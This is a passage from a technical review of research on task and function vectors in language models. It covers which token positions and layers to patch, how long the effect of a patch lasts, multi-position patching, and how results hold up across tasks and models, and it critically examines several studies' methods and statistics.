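Patching vectors from the colon after "Q" into the final colon partly restored the task in some cases, whereas patching them into the corresponding colon after "Q" had done almost nothing. The activation at the colon after "Q" must therefore contain something usable, and at least part of the earlier failure was due to the destination. It may help that both tokens are colons, so that the patched activation already resembles what later layers normally receive at the final colon, but that is a guess. This source also removes the need for a dummy query, because the token comes before the query and the model can't attend forwards, so the vector can't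 contain the query's answer.

In the Qwen3 models, vectors taken from the final colon also worked when patched into several other positions. Attention can evidently carry a good task vector from those positions to the answer, even though the vectors that form there on their own mostly don't restore the task. Yang and colleagues' results with a trained vector at the fourth token also suggest this.

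These transfers were partial and depended on the task and the model, so the final colon remains the sensible default for both extracting the vector and inserting it. The main result is that a vector from one of the other format tokens rarely restores the task *when it goes back into the same kind of token*. This doesn't show that only the final colon contains a usable representation of the task. Li and colleagues conclude that the representations that classifiers detect and those that transfer aren't entirely separate. Classifiers that they trained only on the other four tokens also recognised the task at the final colon, perfectly for single-answer tasks and about 75% of the time for operations on lists.

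### How long the effect lasts

When an answer is longer than one token, the model generates the rest without further intervention, but the patch can still influence later tokens in two ways. The patched position stays in the model's cache, which stores attention data for earlier tokens, so later tokens can attend to it. The tokens already generated under the patch also become part of the input for the next ones.

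Li and colleagues tested this with tasks that need several answers. Some repeat one task, such as giving antonyms, where "fall, everybody, intact" should produce "rise, nobody, broken". Others chain different tasks. For "upper, Greece, artists", the model should give an antonym, a capital city and a French translation ("lower, Athens, artistes"). The researchers put the vector from the final colon into a zero-shot prompt and scored each answer separately. To track the decline from one answer to the next, they used only queries that the model got entirely right with eight examples.

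Accuracy often fell later in the answer. On some tasks that repeat one operation or rearrange a list, the patch supported the whole answer. On the chained tasks it mostly supported only the first part, and the model didn't go on to give the capital or the translation.

The missing parts turned up, in some measure, at the commas. Li and colleagues intervened on the comma just before a later answer, with a vector either from the donor's final colon or from the matching comma in the donor:

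| Model | Next answer, vector from final colon | Next answer, vector from matching comma | Remaining answers, vector from matching comma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 45.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.4% | 29.5% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.3% | 41.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.3% | 19.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.1% | 29.3% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.4% | 24.8% | 1.6% |

The model seems to form a representation of the second task only just before performing it, and the vector at that comma carries information for one answer and almost none for later ones. Accuracy is still lower than for the same tasks on their own. Li and colleagues suggest that the full representation of a later task is split between the colon and the commas, but this experiment doesn't test that directly.

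I would not read the success on repeated tasks as proof that the vector itself persists.

Once the model has written "rise" after "fall", the prompt contains a worked example of an antonym, and that example alone might lead the model to write "nobody". In a chained task, by contrast, the model can't infer from "lower" that a capital city should come next. A simple baseline would be to write the correct first answer into an unpatched zero-shot prompt and measure how often the model then gives the correct second answer.

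Work on steering, where researchers inject vectors to change a model's general behaviour, shows that a single early intervention can affect much later output. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, changed only the activation at the final prompt token, or at that token and the next few, in OLMo 3 and Qwen3 models. This often kept much of the effect of steering every token. After one such change, a model began its reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" and then continued to refuse. Brief steering also affected whether a model put the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, even after a stretch of unsteered reasoning. Zhu and Zhu leave open whether a lasting internal state or the generated text sustains the effect.

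*VERS* (2026) offers a way to separate the two. It steers a reasoning model at every paragraph break, about 36 times per answer, and the effect doesn't fade. To measure the cache's contribution, the study ran 789 finished answers through the model with and without steering, keeping the tokens identical. The edited states in the cache changed the predictions for later tokens very little. This suggests that the generated text and the repeated injections carry most of the effect, at least for this kind of steering. The same test could show whether a task vector patched in at the final colon still raises the probability of "Athens" when the preceding text is the same in both runs.

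### Moving the patch away from a placeholder

The destination can be a token added to the prompt just to receive the patch. In *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation*, Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues (2026) insert a meaningless character as a placeholder and overwrite its activation, to replace an instruction such as "Given a country, return its capital" with one vector. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they take the layer 12 activations of all the instruction's tokens, rather than of a single token, and add them up with weights from a small trained network. They then put the sum into the placeholder at layer 2 of a new prompt that contains only the placeholder and a query such as "Italy".

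On the tasks used in training, accuracy on test items was 85% with the vector, 87% with the full instruction and 34% with an unpatched placeholder. On three new tasks, it was 63% with the vector and 95% with the instruction.

Ardoin and colleagues then varied the placeholder character and the position of the patch relative to it. The choice of character made little difference, as long as it was neutral and always formed a single token. This makes sense because the patch replaces the placeholder's activation early, so information about the original character can reach other tokens only in the first couple of layers.

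Distance from the placeholder mattered more. Accuracy fell as the patch moved towards the start of the prompt, and also as it moved towards the answer, where one might expect it to work better. This is probably because a patch outside the placeholder overwrites something the model needs, such as a chat-format marker or the query itself. At layer 2, little of the information in "Italy" has reached other tokens, so overwriting it there does far more harm than overwriting a final colon at a middle layer. The result therefore isn't evidence against patching the final prompt token, which is usually done at a different layer and with a different type of vector.

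### Aligning, checking and reporting positions

Positions should be matched by their role in the prompt. In the antonym example, position 6 is the final colon in the recipient, but in the donor it is the colon after the first "A", which comes before any complete pair. Copying position 6 into position 6 would inject a vector with no evidence about the task, and the experiment would fail for that trivial reason. Counting from the end works for the tokens after the query. It gives the wrong position for "Q" and its colon if the two queries differ in length, so it is better to find those by searching the token list.

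Some token roles in the source prompt have no counterpart in the target prompt. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patched head outputs from ten-example prompts into zero-shot prompts, on a task where the model must complete a pattern such as ABA or ABB. One group of heads writes to positions that the zero-shot prompt doesn't have, so the experimenters had to leave it out. Patching the other two groups at the query still raised accuracy from 1% to 56% on ABA and from 8% to 73% on ABB. Leaving heads out is better than patching their outputs into an unrelated token, but a paper should report the omission because the patch then covers only part of the mechanism.

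Tokenisation needs checking for every prompt format, because a small change can shift every index. In a second experiment, Ardoin and colleagues built a vector by hand from the prompt "Give me the capital city of a country I name:", giving extra weight to the final token and to positions 4 and 5 ("capital" and "city"). Without the beginning-of-text marker, the same two indices would point to "city" and "of". The vector reached 85% on capitals in the base model but only about 6% in the chat version, where the prompt has a different format. They note that the construction depends on the wording, tokenisation, patch position and scaling. Other common problems are a space after "A:", which may become the final token in place of the colon, and batch padding, which can put a padding token at the last index.

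A methods section should give the source and target positions, the layer used at each, and how often the injection happens. "We took the activation of the final colon in eight-example prompts after layer 14 and overwrote the final colon of the zero-shot prompt after layer 14, once, before generation" is enough for someone else to repeat the patch. Todd and colleagues added their vector again at each new token in some tests, and a reader who missed this would misjudge how long the effect of one injection lasts.

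Concluding that a model has no transferable representation of a task requires testing other positions, with the source and destination varied separately. Five sources and five destinations make 25 pairs, and testing each pair at ten layers gives 250 settings. With 50 queries per setting, that is 12,500 short runs, which is feasible on a small model. The best of the 250 settings will look good partly by luck, so its accuracy should be measured on fresh queries. If no setting works, training a vector at the same destination can show whether that position can influence the answer at all. Failure in every setting would still rule out only single positions, and Cheng and Zhang's failures with single positions inside few-shot prompts suggest that some tasks need more than one.

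## Patching several positions at once

In the antonym prompt, "cold" and "short" both give evidence about the task, and a prompt with five or ten examples contains more such words. If a researcher overwrites the activation at one of them, the model can still infer the task from the rest. Cheng and Zhang therefore compared patching one position with patching many positions in the same run.

### No transfer from one position, 94% from about nineteen

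The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, and eight tasks: putting a word in capitals, giving its first letter, repeating it, counting its letters, doubling a number, naming a word's sentiment, giving an antonym, and continuing a pattern such as "A B A B A". With five examples in the prompt, the model got at least 96% right on every task.

Eight tasks make 56 ordered pairs of a donor task and a recipient task. For each pair, the researchers averaged the activations from ten donor prompts, position by position, and used them to overwrite the activations in ten recipient prompts, each with five examples of the recipient task. For example, when the donor task is capitals and the recipient task is repetition, an unpatched model continues "cat" with "cat cat". If the patch transfers the donor task, the model writes "CAT" instead.

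Overwriting the last token of the last example produced no transfer at any layer, although a probe at that position identified the task perfectly from layer 4 onwards. Overwriting the first token of the query also gave 0% transfer at every layer. Overwriting a separator token gave 0% at layer 14, the only layer tested for that position.

They then overwrote groups of positions at layer 8. For capitals into repetition, with 50 trials per row, the results were:

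| Positions overwritten | Transfer rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every token of all five examples | 96% | 87–99% |
| The output part of all five examples | 94% | 84–98% |
| The input part of all five examples | 0% | 0–7% |

Overwriting only the last example gave 0%. The output part includes the word "Output" and its colon as well as the answer, so five examples supply about 19 positions. For three pairs that transferred well, the researchers also overwrote random subsets of these positions:

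| Output positions overwritten | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | All (about 19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean transfer rate | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 10% | 90% |

More regular subsets did no better. Every second position gave 2%, and the first or last token of each output gave 0%.

Cheng and Zhang conclude that the task is spread across the outputs and that each position contributes something necessary. The numbers also fit a simpler explanation, that the model follows the recipient's own examples as long as enough of them remain intact. The threshold would then measure how redundant those examples are, and would be weak evidence of how widely the donor's task is spread.

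Another of their results supports the simpler explanation. When they varied the number of examples in the recipient from one to eight, the transfer rate stayed at 32–33% across the pairs they tested. A recipient with one example has only a few output positions to overwrite, so a few vectors seem to be enough when no competing examples remain. They also found 0% transfer from donors with one to three examples and 93% from donors with five. But a three-example donor has no activations to put into the recipient's fourth and fifth examples, which presumably stayed unchanged.

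*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) gives a general formula for joint patches of this kind. Let $E(A)$ be the effect of patching component $A$ alone. For two components,

$$E(A,B) = E(A) + E(B) + I(A,B)$$

where $I$ is the interaction, the part of the joint effect that neither patch produces alone. The paper applies this to attention heads, but the arithmetic is the same for token positions. In the capitals-to-repetition experiment, the effects of single positions were zero, so the whole 94% came from interactions. No ranking of single positions could have predicted it. Interactions can also make a larger patch weaker. In GPT-2 small, on a task where the model picks which of two names completes a sentence, patching all 144 heads reduced the model's preference for the right name by 3.68, while patching only 26 selected heads reduced it by about 4.7.

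### Which pairs transferred

The 94% comes from one of the best pairs. Cheng and Zhang report a mean of 16.7% over all 56 pairs, and only seven pairs reached 50%. The mean is approximate, because the 56 rates in their appendix average 12.3% and their counts of high, moderate and near-zero pairs total 57. The donor task in all seven pairs was capitals, repetition or letter counting. The antonym task never transferred to any other task.

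Some of the zeros follow from the choice of tasks. The query comes from the recipient task, so when doubling is the donor task, the model would have to double a word such as "cat". That has no right answer, and all seven pairs with doubling as the donor scored 0%. With capitals as the donor and doubling as the recipient, the score was 100%, but "5" in capitals is still "5", so a model that just copied the number would also score 100%. The scoring seems a more likely cause of this difference than the one Cheng and Zhang suggest, which is that a template for words is general enough to fit numbers but not the reverse. They call this a post-hoc explanation.

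They take the results as a whole to show that the example outputs carry a template for the answer's format, and not an abstract rule. To test this, they patched between versions of the same task:

| Donor format | Recipient format | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| "CAT" | "CAT." | 0% |
| "5" | "five" | 0% |
| "cat cat" | "cat, cat" | 90% |
| "positive" or "negative" | "good" or "bad" | 100% |
| "positive" or "negative" | "+" or "-" | 55% |

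The most striking case is the added full stop, where transfer fails even though the rule is identical. But an added comma hardly matters, and transfer from capitals to letter counting reached 80% even though one task produces a word and the other a digit. Format clearly affects some transfers, but these tests don't show that the vectors carry only format.

The researchers also argue that the two answers must have the same number of tokens. Their evidence is that repetition transferred at 100% into a task that asks for a word twice, and at 0% when the task asks for the word three or four times. But when the recipient task asks for a word twice, both tasks have the same answer, so an unpatched model would also score 100%. In their appendix, the researchers report no significant correlation between transfer and the difference in token counts.

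### What the controls rule out

Cheng and Zhang replaced the layer 14 activation at the last example token with zeros in one test and random numbers in another. Accuracy on the recipient's task stayed at 100% both times. Adding noise with three times the normal spread of the activations did no harm at this token in any layer. The model evidently doesn't need the activation at this token, so it isn't surprising that a transplant there had no effect.

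Noise at the first query token reduced accuracy by 53–100% in layers 0 to 14, and by at most 7% from layer 16 onward. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the query position is necessary for the task. But this token is part of the input word, so noise there can prevent the model from answering "CAT" by destroying the input "cat", whether or not the position carries information about the task.

The same problem affects the transplants at the first query token. They replaced the start of "cat" in an early layer with an average over ten other queries, so the model could hardly have given the right answer for "cat" under either task. The 0% result is therefore weak evidence about where the model represents the task.

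The controls for the multi-position patch covered six pairs with 20 trials each. Activations from a random source and noise of the same magnitude both gave 0% on every pair. However, four pairs also scored 0% with the real donor activations, so the controls are uninformative for those four. The informative pair is capitals into repetition, where the real activations gave 95%. This is good evidence that the content of the activations matters for that pair.

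The remaining control shuffled the donor activations among the positions. The main text reports 0% transfer for this control, but the table lists 55% from the capitals task to the repetition task. The appendix also reports the 55% and suggests that some shuffled vectors happened to land in compatible positions. If so, exact alignment helps but isn't essential for this pair.

The samples are small. The 55% rate is 11 successes in 20 trials, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 34% to 74%. Most cells of the 56-pair matrix and the format tests use ten trials, and zero successes in ten is compatible with a true rate of up to 28%. The layer results also have a reporting problem. Every layer except layer 8 supposedly had ten trials, but ten trials can't produce the reported transfer rates of 15% at layer 4 and 18% at layer 14.

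### Why one arrow was enough in 2023

These results seem to contradict the 2023 results of Hendel and colleagues, who got most of the few-shot accuracy from a single activation, but the two groups patched different tokens. In the antonym prompt, the last example token would be "short" at position 15, and the first query token would be "early" at position 19. Hendel and colleagues overwrote the counterpart of the colon at position 22, the final prompt token, which Cheng and Zhang never tested.

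Cheng and Zhang also used recipient prompts containing five examples of another task, whereas most of the 2023 results come from zero-shot recipients. This can't be the whole explanation, because patching at the final arrow also worked when Hendel and colleagues used prompts with examples of a competing task.

The position probably explains most of the difference. Overwriting the final token replaces the information it has received from the examples, whereas after "short" is overwritten, the final token can still receive information about the recipient's task from every other example.

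A competing task may be much harder to displace by adding a vector than by overwriting activations. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, added a function vector for a comparison task, such as picking the largest item, to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Success rose from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task unclear, but stayed at 0% when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. That could be because adding a vector leaves the prompt's own task information in place, though the models and tasks also differ from those in the 2023 experiment.

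Cheng and Zhang suggest instead that earlier experiments succeeded because averaging over prompts captures information from many positions. This doesn't fit the arrow vector, which came from a single prompt, or their own single-position patches, which failed even though they used averages over ten prompts. Their results show that patching a single example token isn't enough, but leave open whether patching the final prompt token would be. Repeating their 56 pairs with the patch at the final colon would test this directly.

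The two sets of results are compatible if the examples' outputs supply the information that the final token collects. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* tested this in Gemma 2 2B by cutting attention between chosen positions in all layers. It kept the connections from each example's input to its output, from the outputs to the last separator before the answer, and from the query to that separator. On three of five tasks, the model kept at least 85% of the full model's accuracy. On the other two tasks, capitalisation and capital cities, accuracy fell below 60% of the full model's and recovered only when the study restored connections between examples.

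The study then changed what the outputs passed to the last separator. Using information from different examples of the same task didn't hurt performance, but using pairs that broke the rule largely destroyed it. So the separator receives the task from the outputs and doesn't depend on the particular words. Cutting off the earlier separators had little effect on performance. If the same is true of Llama, the answers probably contributed more to the effect of Cheng and Zhang's patch than the "Output:" labels in front of them.

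### Tasks that don't condense into one vector

In *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked whether the final token always collects all the information the model needs. They compared tasks that draw on knowledge from training, such as naming a capital, with categorisation tasks whose rule the model must work out from the prompt. In one categorisation task, the model sees strings labelled 0 or 1 and has to discover that 1 means more than five characters. No single labelled string shows where that boundary lies, whereas one example can suggest that a task is about capitals.

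They first erased the example answers by setting the activations at those positions to zero. On capitals, accuracy held up until they had erased every answer, so the answers are highly redundant. On categorisation, accuracy fell gradually as they erased more answers, which suggests that each example adds information about the boundary.

They then compared a patch at the final token, which they call a global task vector, with a patch at all the example answers, which they call local task vectors. In LLaMA 7B, the global vector restored performance on capitals but stayed near the 50% chance level on categorising strings. Local vectors from the middle layers restored much of the accuracy. These are the best results over all layers for several tasks, with each kind of vector taken either from one prompt or from an average over many:

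| Model and task | With examples | Global, one prompt | Global, averaged | Local, one prompt | Local, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, capitals | 86% | 83% | 92% | 80% | 83% |
| LLaMA 7B, string length | 79% | 49% | 63% | 66% | 58% |
| Llama 3 8B, string length | 83% | 63% | 65% | 72% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B, comparing two numbers | 57% | 59% | 80% | 57% | 52% |

With vectors from one prompt, local patching does clearly better on string length. Averaging removes most of this advantage in Llama 3 8B and reverses it in LLaMA 7B. This makes sense because the first example may have the label 0 in one prompt and 1 in the next, so averaging over both blurs the boundary. Vicuna doesn't fit the general pattern, because the averaged global vector does better than the examples themselves. Zheng and colleagues say that neither kind of vector works consistently across tasks and models, and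 that they can't yet explain why.

The choice of recipient prompts also gave the local vectors an advantage. The global vector was patched into a zero-shot prompt, while the local vectors were patched into a prompt with the same number of examples but random labels, which already shows the answer format. When the global patch failed, the model often produced something other than a label, which counted as wrong. A fairer comparison would patch both kinds of vector into prompts with random labels. If the global vector then did as well as the local ones, the original failure would have been mostly a failure to produce the right answer format.

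Li and colleagues had little success on the counting tasks with a vector from the final colon. Local vectors might do better on these tasks, but the categorisation results don't show that, since counting fruits doesn't require the model to find an arbitrary boundary.

### A vector that works like one example

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* gives a mathematical reason why one vector may be too little. The paper studies a simplified transformer with linear attention, trained to infer a linear map from pairs of inputs and outputs. The vector at the final arrow turns out to be a weighted combination of the examples. If the columns of $X$ and $Y$ hold the example inputs and outputs, and $\beta$ holds the weights, the vector contains $X\beta$ and $Y\beta$, which together look like one blended example. From this, the simplified model estimates the map

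$$W = (Y\beta)(X\beta)^\top$$

This matrix has rank one, which means that everything it produces is a multiple of the single vector $Y\beta$. Now consider a task that works in both directions, such as turning "a" into "A" and "B" into "b". The map must satisfy $Wx = y$ and $Wy = x$. Both $x$ and $y$ are then multiples of $Y\beta$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. It follows that

$$x = Wy = cWx = cy = c^2x$$

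and $c$ must be 1 or −1. A rank-one map can therefore copy a vector or reverse its sign, but can't swap two vectors in any other way.

The researchers tested the prediction on LLaMA 7B with ten examples. Each cell gives accuracy with the examples, then with the injected vector:

| Task | One direction | Other direction | Both directions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 100% / 91% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 55% |
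| Present tense and gerund | 99% / 95% | 100% / 97% | 80% / 41% |
| Singular and plural | 88% / 78% | 94% / 89% | 76% / 51% |
| English and French | 83% / 84% | 82% / 70% | 54% / 35% |

Letter case gives the clearest result. The vector works for each direction on its own, but on the mixed task it gives the right letter in the wrong case about half the time. The English and French result is weaker evidence about the vector, because the model struggles with that mixed task even when it has the examples.

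Antonyms are an exception, at 83% with the examples and 73% with the vector. The paper matches them to the case $y = -x$, but it seems unlikely that a real model represents every word as the exact negative of its opposite. Todd and colleagues argued that later layers apply a nonlinear computation to antonyms, and the rank-one limit need not apply to such a computation. The theory therefore predicts the failures well but doesn't prove that they have the same cause in a real model.

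If a vector works like one example, several vectors should work better than one. The researchers tried this in Llama 13B by overwriting every arrow in a few-shot prompt with a vector from a different ten-example prompt. The prompts kept their real examples. The averages over five groups of tasks were:

| Examples in the recipient | No patch | Final arrow only | Every arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.9% | 80.8% | 81.5% |
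| 4 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 85.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from the final arrow, and the other arrows add about one point. On the two-way tasks they add about two points, from 70.4% to 72.5% with four examples. This gain is real but far too small to overcome the limit. The earlier arrows may be poor places to inject a task, as the Gemma 2 finding about earlier separators suggests.

### How close the patch comes to replacing the prompt

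Each activation in Llama-3.2-3B has 3,072 numbers. A patch at the final token replaces all the examples with 3,072 numbers, while a patch at 19 output positions uses 58,368. The larger patch may well work better, but its success is weaker evidence that the model has condensed the task.

In the extreme case, a researcher overwrites every position after some layer. The remaining layers then receive exactly what they received in the donor run, so they must produce the donor's output. This would happen even if the model did not represent a task at all. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a single-position version of this as a sanity check. In Mamba-130M, a language model without attention, patching after the last block at the position that determines the answer gave a recovery of exactly 1.000.

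Patching all five examples in Cheng and Zhang's experiment is fairly close to replacing the recipient's examples with the donor's in the prompt text. From layer 8 onwards, only the query, the format tokens around it and anything else outside the examples still come from the recipient. The result is not trivial, though, because the donor activations were averages over ten prompts with different words. At layer 0, where an activation contains little besides its own token, the same patch transferred only 5%. The 96% at layer 8 suggests that by then the activations have something in common across prompts for the same task.

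Putting the same vector into every position would test how compact this common part is. Zheng and colleagues did something similar when they averaged the local vectors within a prompt. In LLaMA 7B, accuracy fell to 0% on all five knowledge tasks, including capitals, where separate local vectors had given 80%. The vectors at different answers are therefore not interchangeable copies of a single task vector. The result also fits poorly with the group's account, in which local vectors converge on knowledge tasks and remain different on categorisation. By that account, averaging should have done more damage on string length, but accuracy there stayed at 66%.

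Patching many positions also makes alignment harder. Ardoin and colleagues suggest that several vectors could carry more information than their single one, but would need more careful placement. If a donor's answer is one token long and the recipient's is two, all later positions no longer match unless the researcher aligns the examples one by one. Zheng and colleagues avoided this by inserting a special character that made the tokeniser split strings of equal length into equal numbers of tokens. They then removed the character's own token.

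A study that patches several positions should report how many vectors it injects and plot accuracy against that number. It should also test the recipient prompt with its examples replaced by the donor's as ordinary text. If 19 vectors give 94% accuracy and the swapped text gives 98%, the patch has reproduced most of the effect of changing the prompt. If two vectors give 90%, the model has condensed the examples into a much smaller representation. Leaving competing examples out of the recipient prompt would help distinguish these cases, because the patch would then need vectors only to supply the donor's task, not to remove the recipient's.

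## Choosing the layer and testing other tasks and models

An injection at the right position can still fail if it is in the wrong layer. The best layer varies between tasks and models, so a result from GPT-J on antonyms may not hold for a newer model or a harder task.

### Running a layer sweep

A layer sweep repeats the injection at every layer. In the antonym experiment, the researcher records the activation of the final colon after each layer in a single donor run. The researcher then puts each activation into the same layer of the recipient, measures accuracy over many queries, and plots accuracy against layer. Hendel and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in LLaMA models of different sizes and depths.

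As in a search over positions, the highest point on the curve is partly luck. Methods that choose a layer separately for each task often use 32 labelled examples, according to *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. Suppose a researcher tests each of a model's 32 layers with that many queries, and the true accuracy is 50% at every layer. Each measurement then has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest-scoring layer would score about 68% on average. Because the layers share the same queries, their errors are correlated, which reduces the inflation but doesn't eliminate it.

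Choosing the layer on development queries and then measuring accuracy at that layer on separate test queries avoids this problem. Neither set should include word pairs from the donor prompts. A small development set makes the choice of layer unreliable, so a layer in the middle of a broad plateau in accuracy is safer than one at an isolated spike.

### Why middle layers usually do best

If the patched layer is too early, the activation at the donor's colon may not yet contain much information from the examples. The recipient's remaining layers also add outputs computed from a prompt without examples, and these can outweigh the patch's task signal. If the patched layer is too late, the donor's activation mostly encodes the answer to the donor's own query, and the recipient has too few layers left to apply the task to its query.

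Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, observed both failures in an experiment on retrieval. Each prompt contained a context, such as a short story, and a request, such as a question about the story's city. They overwrote the last token's activation in one run with the activation from a run that had a different story and a different question. Say the donor's story takes place in Valencia and its question asks for the city, while the recipient's story is about Bob in Paris and its question asks for the main character. In Pythia-2.8b, which has 32 layers, the results followed this pattern:

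| Layer of the patch | Answer | What the answer combines |
|---|---|---|
| Before 13 | Bob | Recipient's question, recipient's story |
| 15–16 | Paris | Donor's question, recipient's story |
| After 27 | Valencia | Donor's question, donor's story |

Variengien and Winsor call the middle result request-patching. At layers 15 and 16, the model answered the donor's question about the recipient's story as accurately as it answers ordinary prompts. Transfer went from none at layer 14 to full at layer 15. They think that the model works out the question at earlier tokens over several layers, and that attention then moves the result to the last token.

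They repeated the experiment on 18 models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 2 70B, with 15 tasks that included question answering, translation and reading code. They kept the 106 combinations of model and task where the unpatched model was at least 70% accurate. In 98 of these, patching at the best layer gave the request-patched answer at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives a correct answer. Patching also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the activation can't have encoded only the prompt's layout.

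Variengien and Winsor report in a 2023 preprint that the effective layers for question answering were between 40% and 80% of the way up in every model they tested. The best layer was earlier for a simple pattern-copying task, except in Llama 2 70B, where it was between layers 39 and 43 of 80 for every task.

These prompts state the request in words, whereas a few-shot prompt leaves the model to infer it, so the timing may differ. Still, the experiment suggests a useful check for task vectors. If the donor's dummy query is "early" and the recipient's query is "wide", the researcher can count how often patching at each layer produces the unpatched continuation, "narrow" or "late". Mostly unpatched continuations suggest that the patched layer was too early or that the vector is weak. An output of "late" means that the layer was too late and the patch copied the donor's answer.

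*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) chose layers by a different criterion, how well a small set of task-related directions accounts for the activations. In pretrained models, the chosen layers were between 41% and 71% of the model's depth. Later layers still contained information about the task, but a linear projection could no longer recover it as a separate direction.

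### How a fixed layer can hide a working vector

Some experimenters skip the sweep and inject at about one third of the model's depth, the setting that Todd and colleagues used for function vectors. In Pythia-2.8b, that is around layer 11. Request-patching has no effect there, although it works almost perfectly five layers higher. A researcher who tested only layer 11 would wrongly conclude that the last token never holds a transferable version of the question.

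The one-third rule probably works better for function vectors than for copied activations. A function vector includes outputs from heads above the injection point, so it contains the collected task information whichever layer it is injected into, whereas an activation copied from layer 11 contains only what the first 11 layers have computed. Varying the donor and recipient layers separately would show whether injection fails at an early layer because the vector lacks some of the task information or because the recipient layer can't use it.

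Function vectors don't all follow the rule either. Wang and colleagues, citing the original work, describe accuracy as stable in the early layers, highest about a third of the way through the model, and much lower after that. They searched only roughly the first third of the layers in the Gemma 2 models, but went up to layer 19 of 28 in Llama 3.2 3B and layer 22 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

### Sweeping the strength when adding

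Overwriting needs no strength setting, but adding does, because the recipient's own activation may be much larger than the vector.

Suppose the recipient's activation has length 100, the function vector has length 5, and the two are at right angles. Adding the vector at strength 1 turns the activation by about 3 degrees. Later layers rescale the activation before they use it, so this small change in direction is nearly the only effect the vector has on them. The turn grows to about 27 degrees at strength 10 and about 79 degrees at strength 100, where little of the recipient's own information about "wide" survives.

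Researchers therefore need to search over strength and layer together, because activations often grow from layer to layer, and a strength that works at layer 5 may be too weak at layer 20. Wang and colleagues tried strengths up to 4 on the Llama 3.2 models but up to 30 on Gemma 2 9B and 27B. These are search ranges, not best values, but they show that a failure at strength 1 would mean little on an unfamiliar model. Li and colleagues suspected that function vectors failed on Gemma 3 because of growing activations, and a wide strength sweep would be a natural way to test that.

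### Thirty-six models from fourteen families

In the largest test across models, *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tried function vectors on 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They also tried Hendel and colleagues' kind of task vector, except on Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, where software changes prevented this. The 11 tasks were antonyms, past tenses, capital cities, and translation between English and four other languages in both directions.

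For every combination of model and task, they searched all layers. The default version of the function vector used strength 1 and a few fixed numbers of heads. The tuned version tried eight strengths from 0.5 to 64 and eight head counts from 2 to 1,024. This table gives the share of combinations in which the best setting reached a given fraction of five-example accuracy:

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
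|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, tuned | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Tuning the strength and the number of heads more than doubled the share of combinations that reached 90%. But about a quarter of all combinations did not reach half of the five-example accuracy at any setting.

These figures are optimistic because the study measured each function vector on 50 word pairs and took the maximum over all settings, with no separate test set. For a 32-layer model, eight strengths and eight head counts make 2,048 settings, so some of the improvement from tuning is luck. The fractions also don't account for zero-shot accuracy, so a useless vector could pass the 50% mark on a task that the model gets about half right without examples. Since both problems inflate the results, they make the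 successes less convincing and the failures more convincing.

The failures don't follow a simple pattern. Da Silva and colleagues give Pythia 6.9B and Qwen2.5 7B as examples of models that behave unreliably with task vectors, although Pythia 6.9B was one of the models in the original 2023 experiments. Qwen2 7B failed on many tasks, while GPT-J did reasonably well on all the tasks. The seven models with at least 13 billion parameters all worked fairly well with task vectors.

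With function vectors, many models did poorly at translating out of English, and Da Silva and colleagues found especially weak results on Gemma 2 27B. Models with further training after pretraining, such as instruction tuning, did better on average than their base versions with function vectors, but mostly the same or worse with task vectors. The researchers compared features such as the number of layers and heads, vocabulary size and type of attention, and found nothing that predicted which models would fail.

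Some models that seemed to fail did respond to function vectors built from more heads. On capital cities, GPT-J came close to its best accuracy with a vector built from 2 of its 448 heads. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the vector had no real effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's total. Translation out of English also tended to need 64 or 128 heads. A researcher who used only ten heads, as in the original GPT-J experiment, could easily miss these effects. But a vector that needs half the heads is poor evidence that a small set of heads is responsible for the task.

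Task vectors often performed well at their best layer but poorly on average across layers, so their success depended heavily on choosing the right layer. The best layers for function vectors also varied widely across models and tasks. A full search is practical for small models, since building a function vector and searching its settings took a little over two hours per task on an older GPU.

Da Silva and colleagues conclude that the assumptions behind both methods are flawed. Their results refute the assumption that a method tested on a few models will work on others with the same settings. The results are weaker evidence that the failing models lack a transferable task representation, since the study tested only these two ways of building a vector and injected each into a single layer.

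### Layer 15 on three thousand tasks

Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, varied the tasks instead and used only one model, Llama 3 8B. They started from a public collection of instructions and had two Qwen models write at least 30 input–output pairs for each suitable one. This produced 3,096 tasks, including classifying topics, rewriting sentences and describing things. Many have no single correct answer, so a language model gave each output two scores from 0 to 10, one for format and one for correctness.

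The researchers swept the layers on 1,000 randomly chosen tasks, using seven examples in each donor prompt. Average correctness peaked around layer 15 of 32, and they used that layer for the remaining experiments. With so many tasks and only 32 layers to choose from, the peak is very unlikely to be due to luck. But even at layer 15 the average was below 3 out of 10, and the researchers say that task vectors work well on only a small subset of the tasks.

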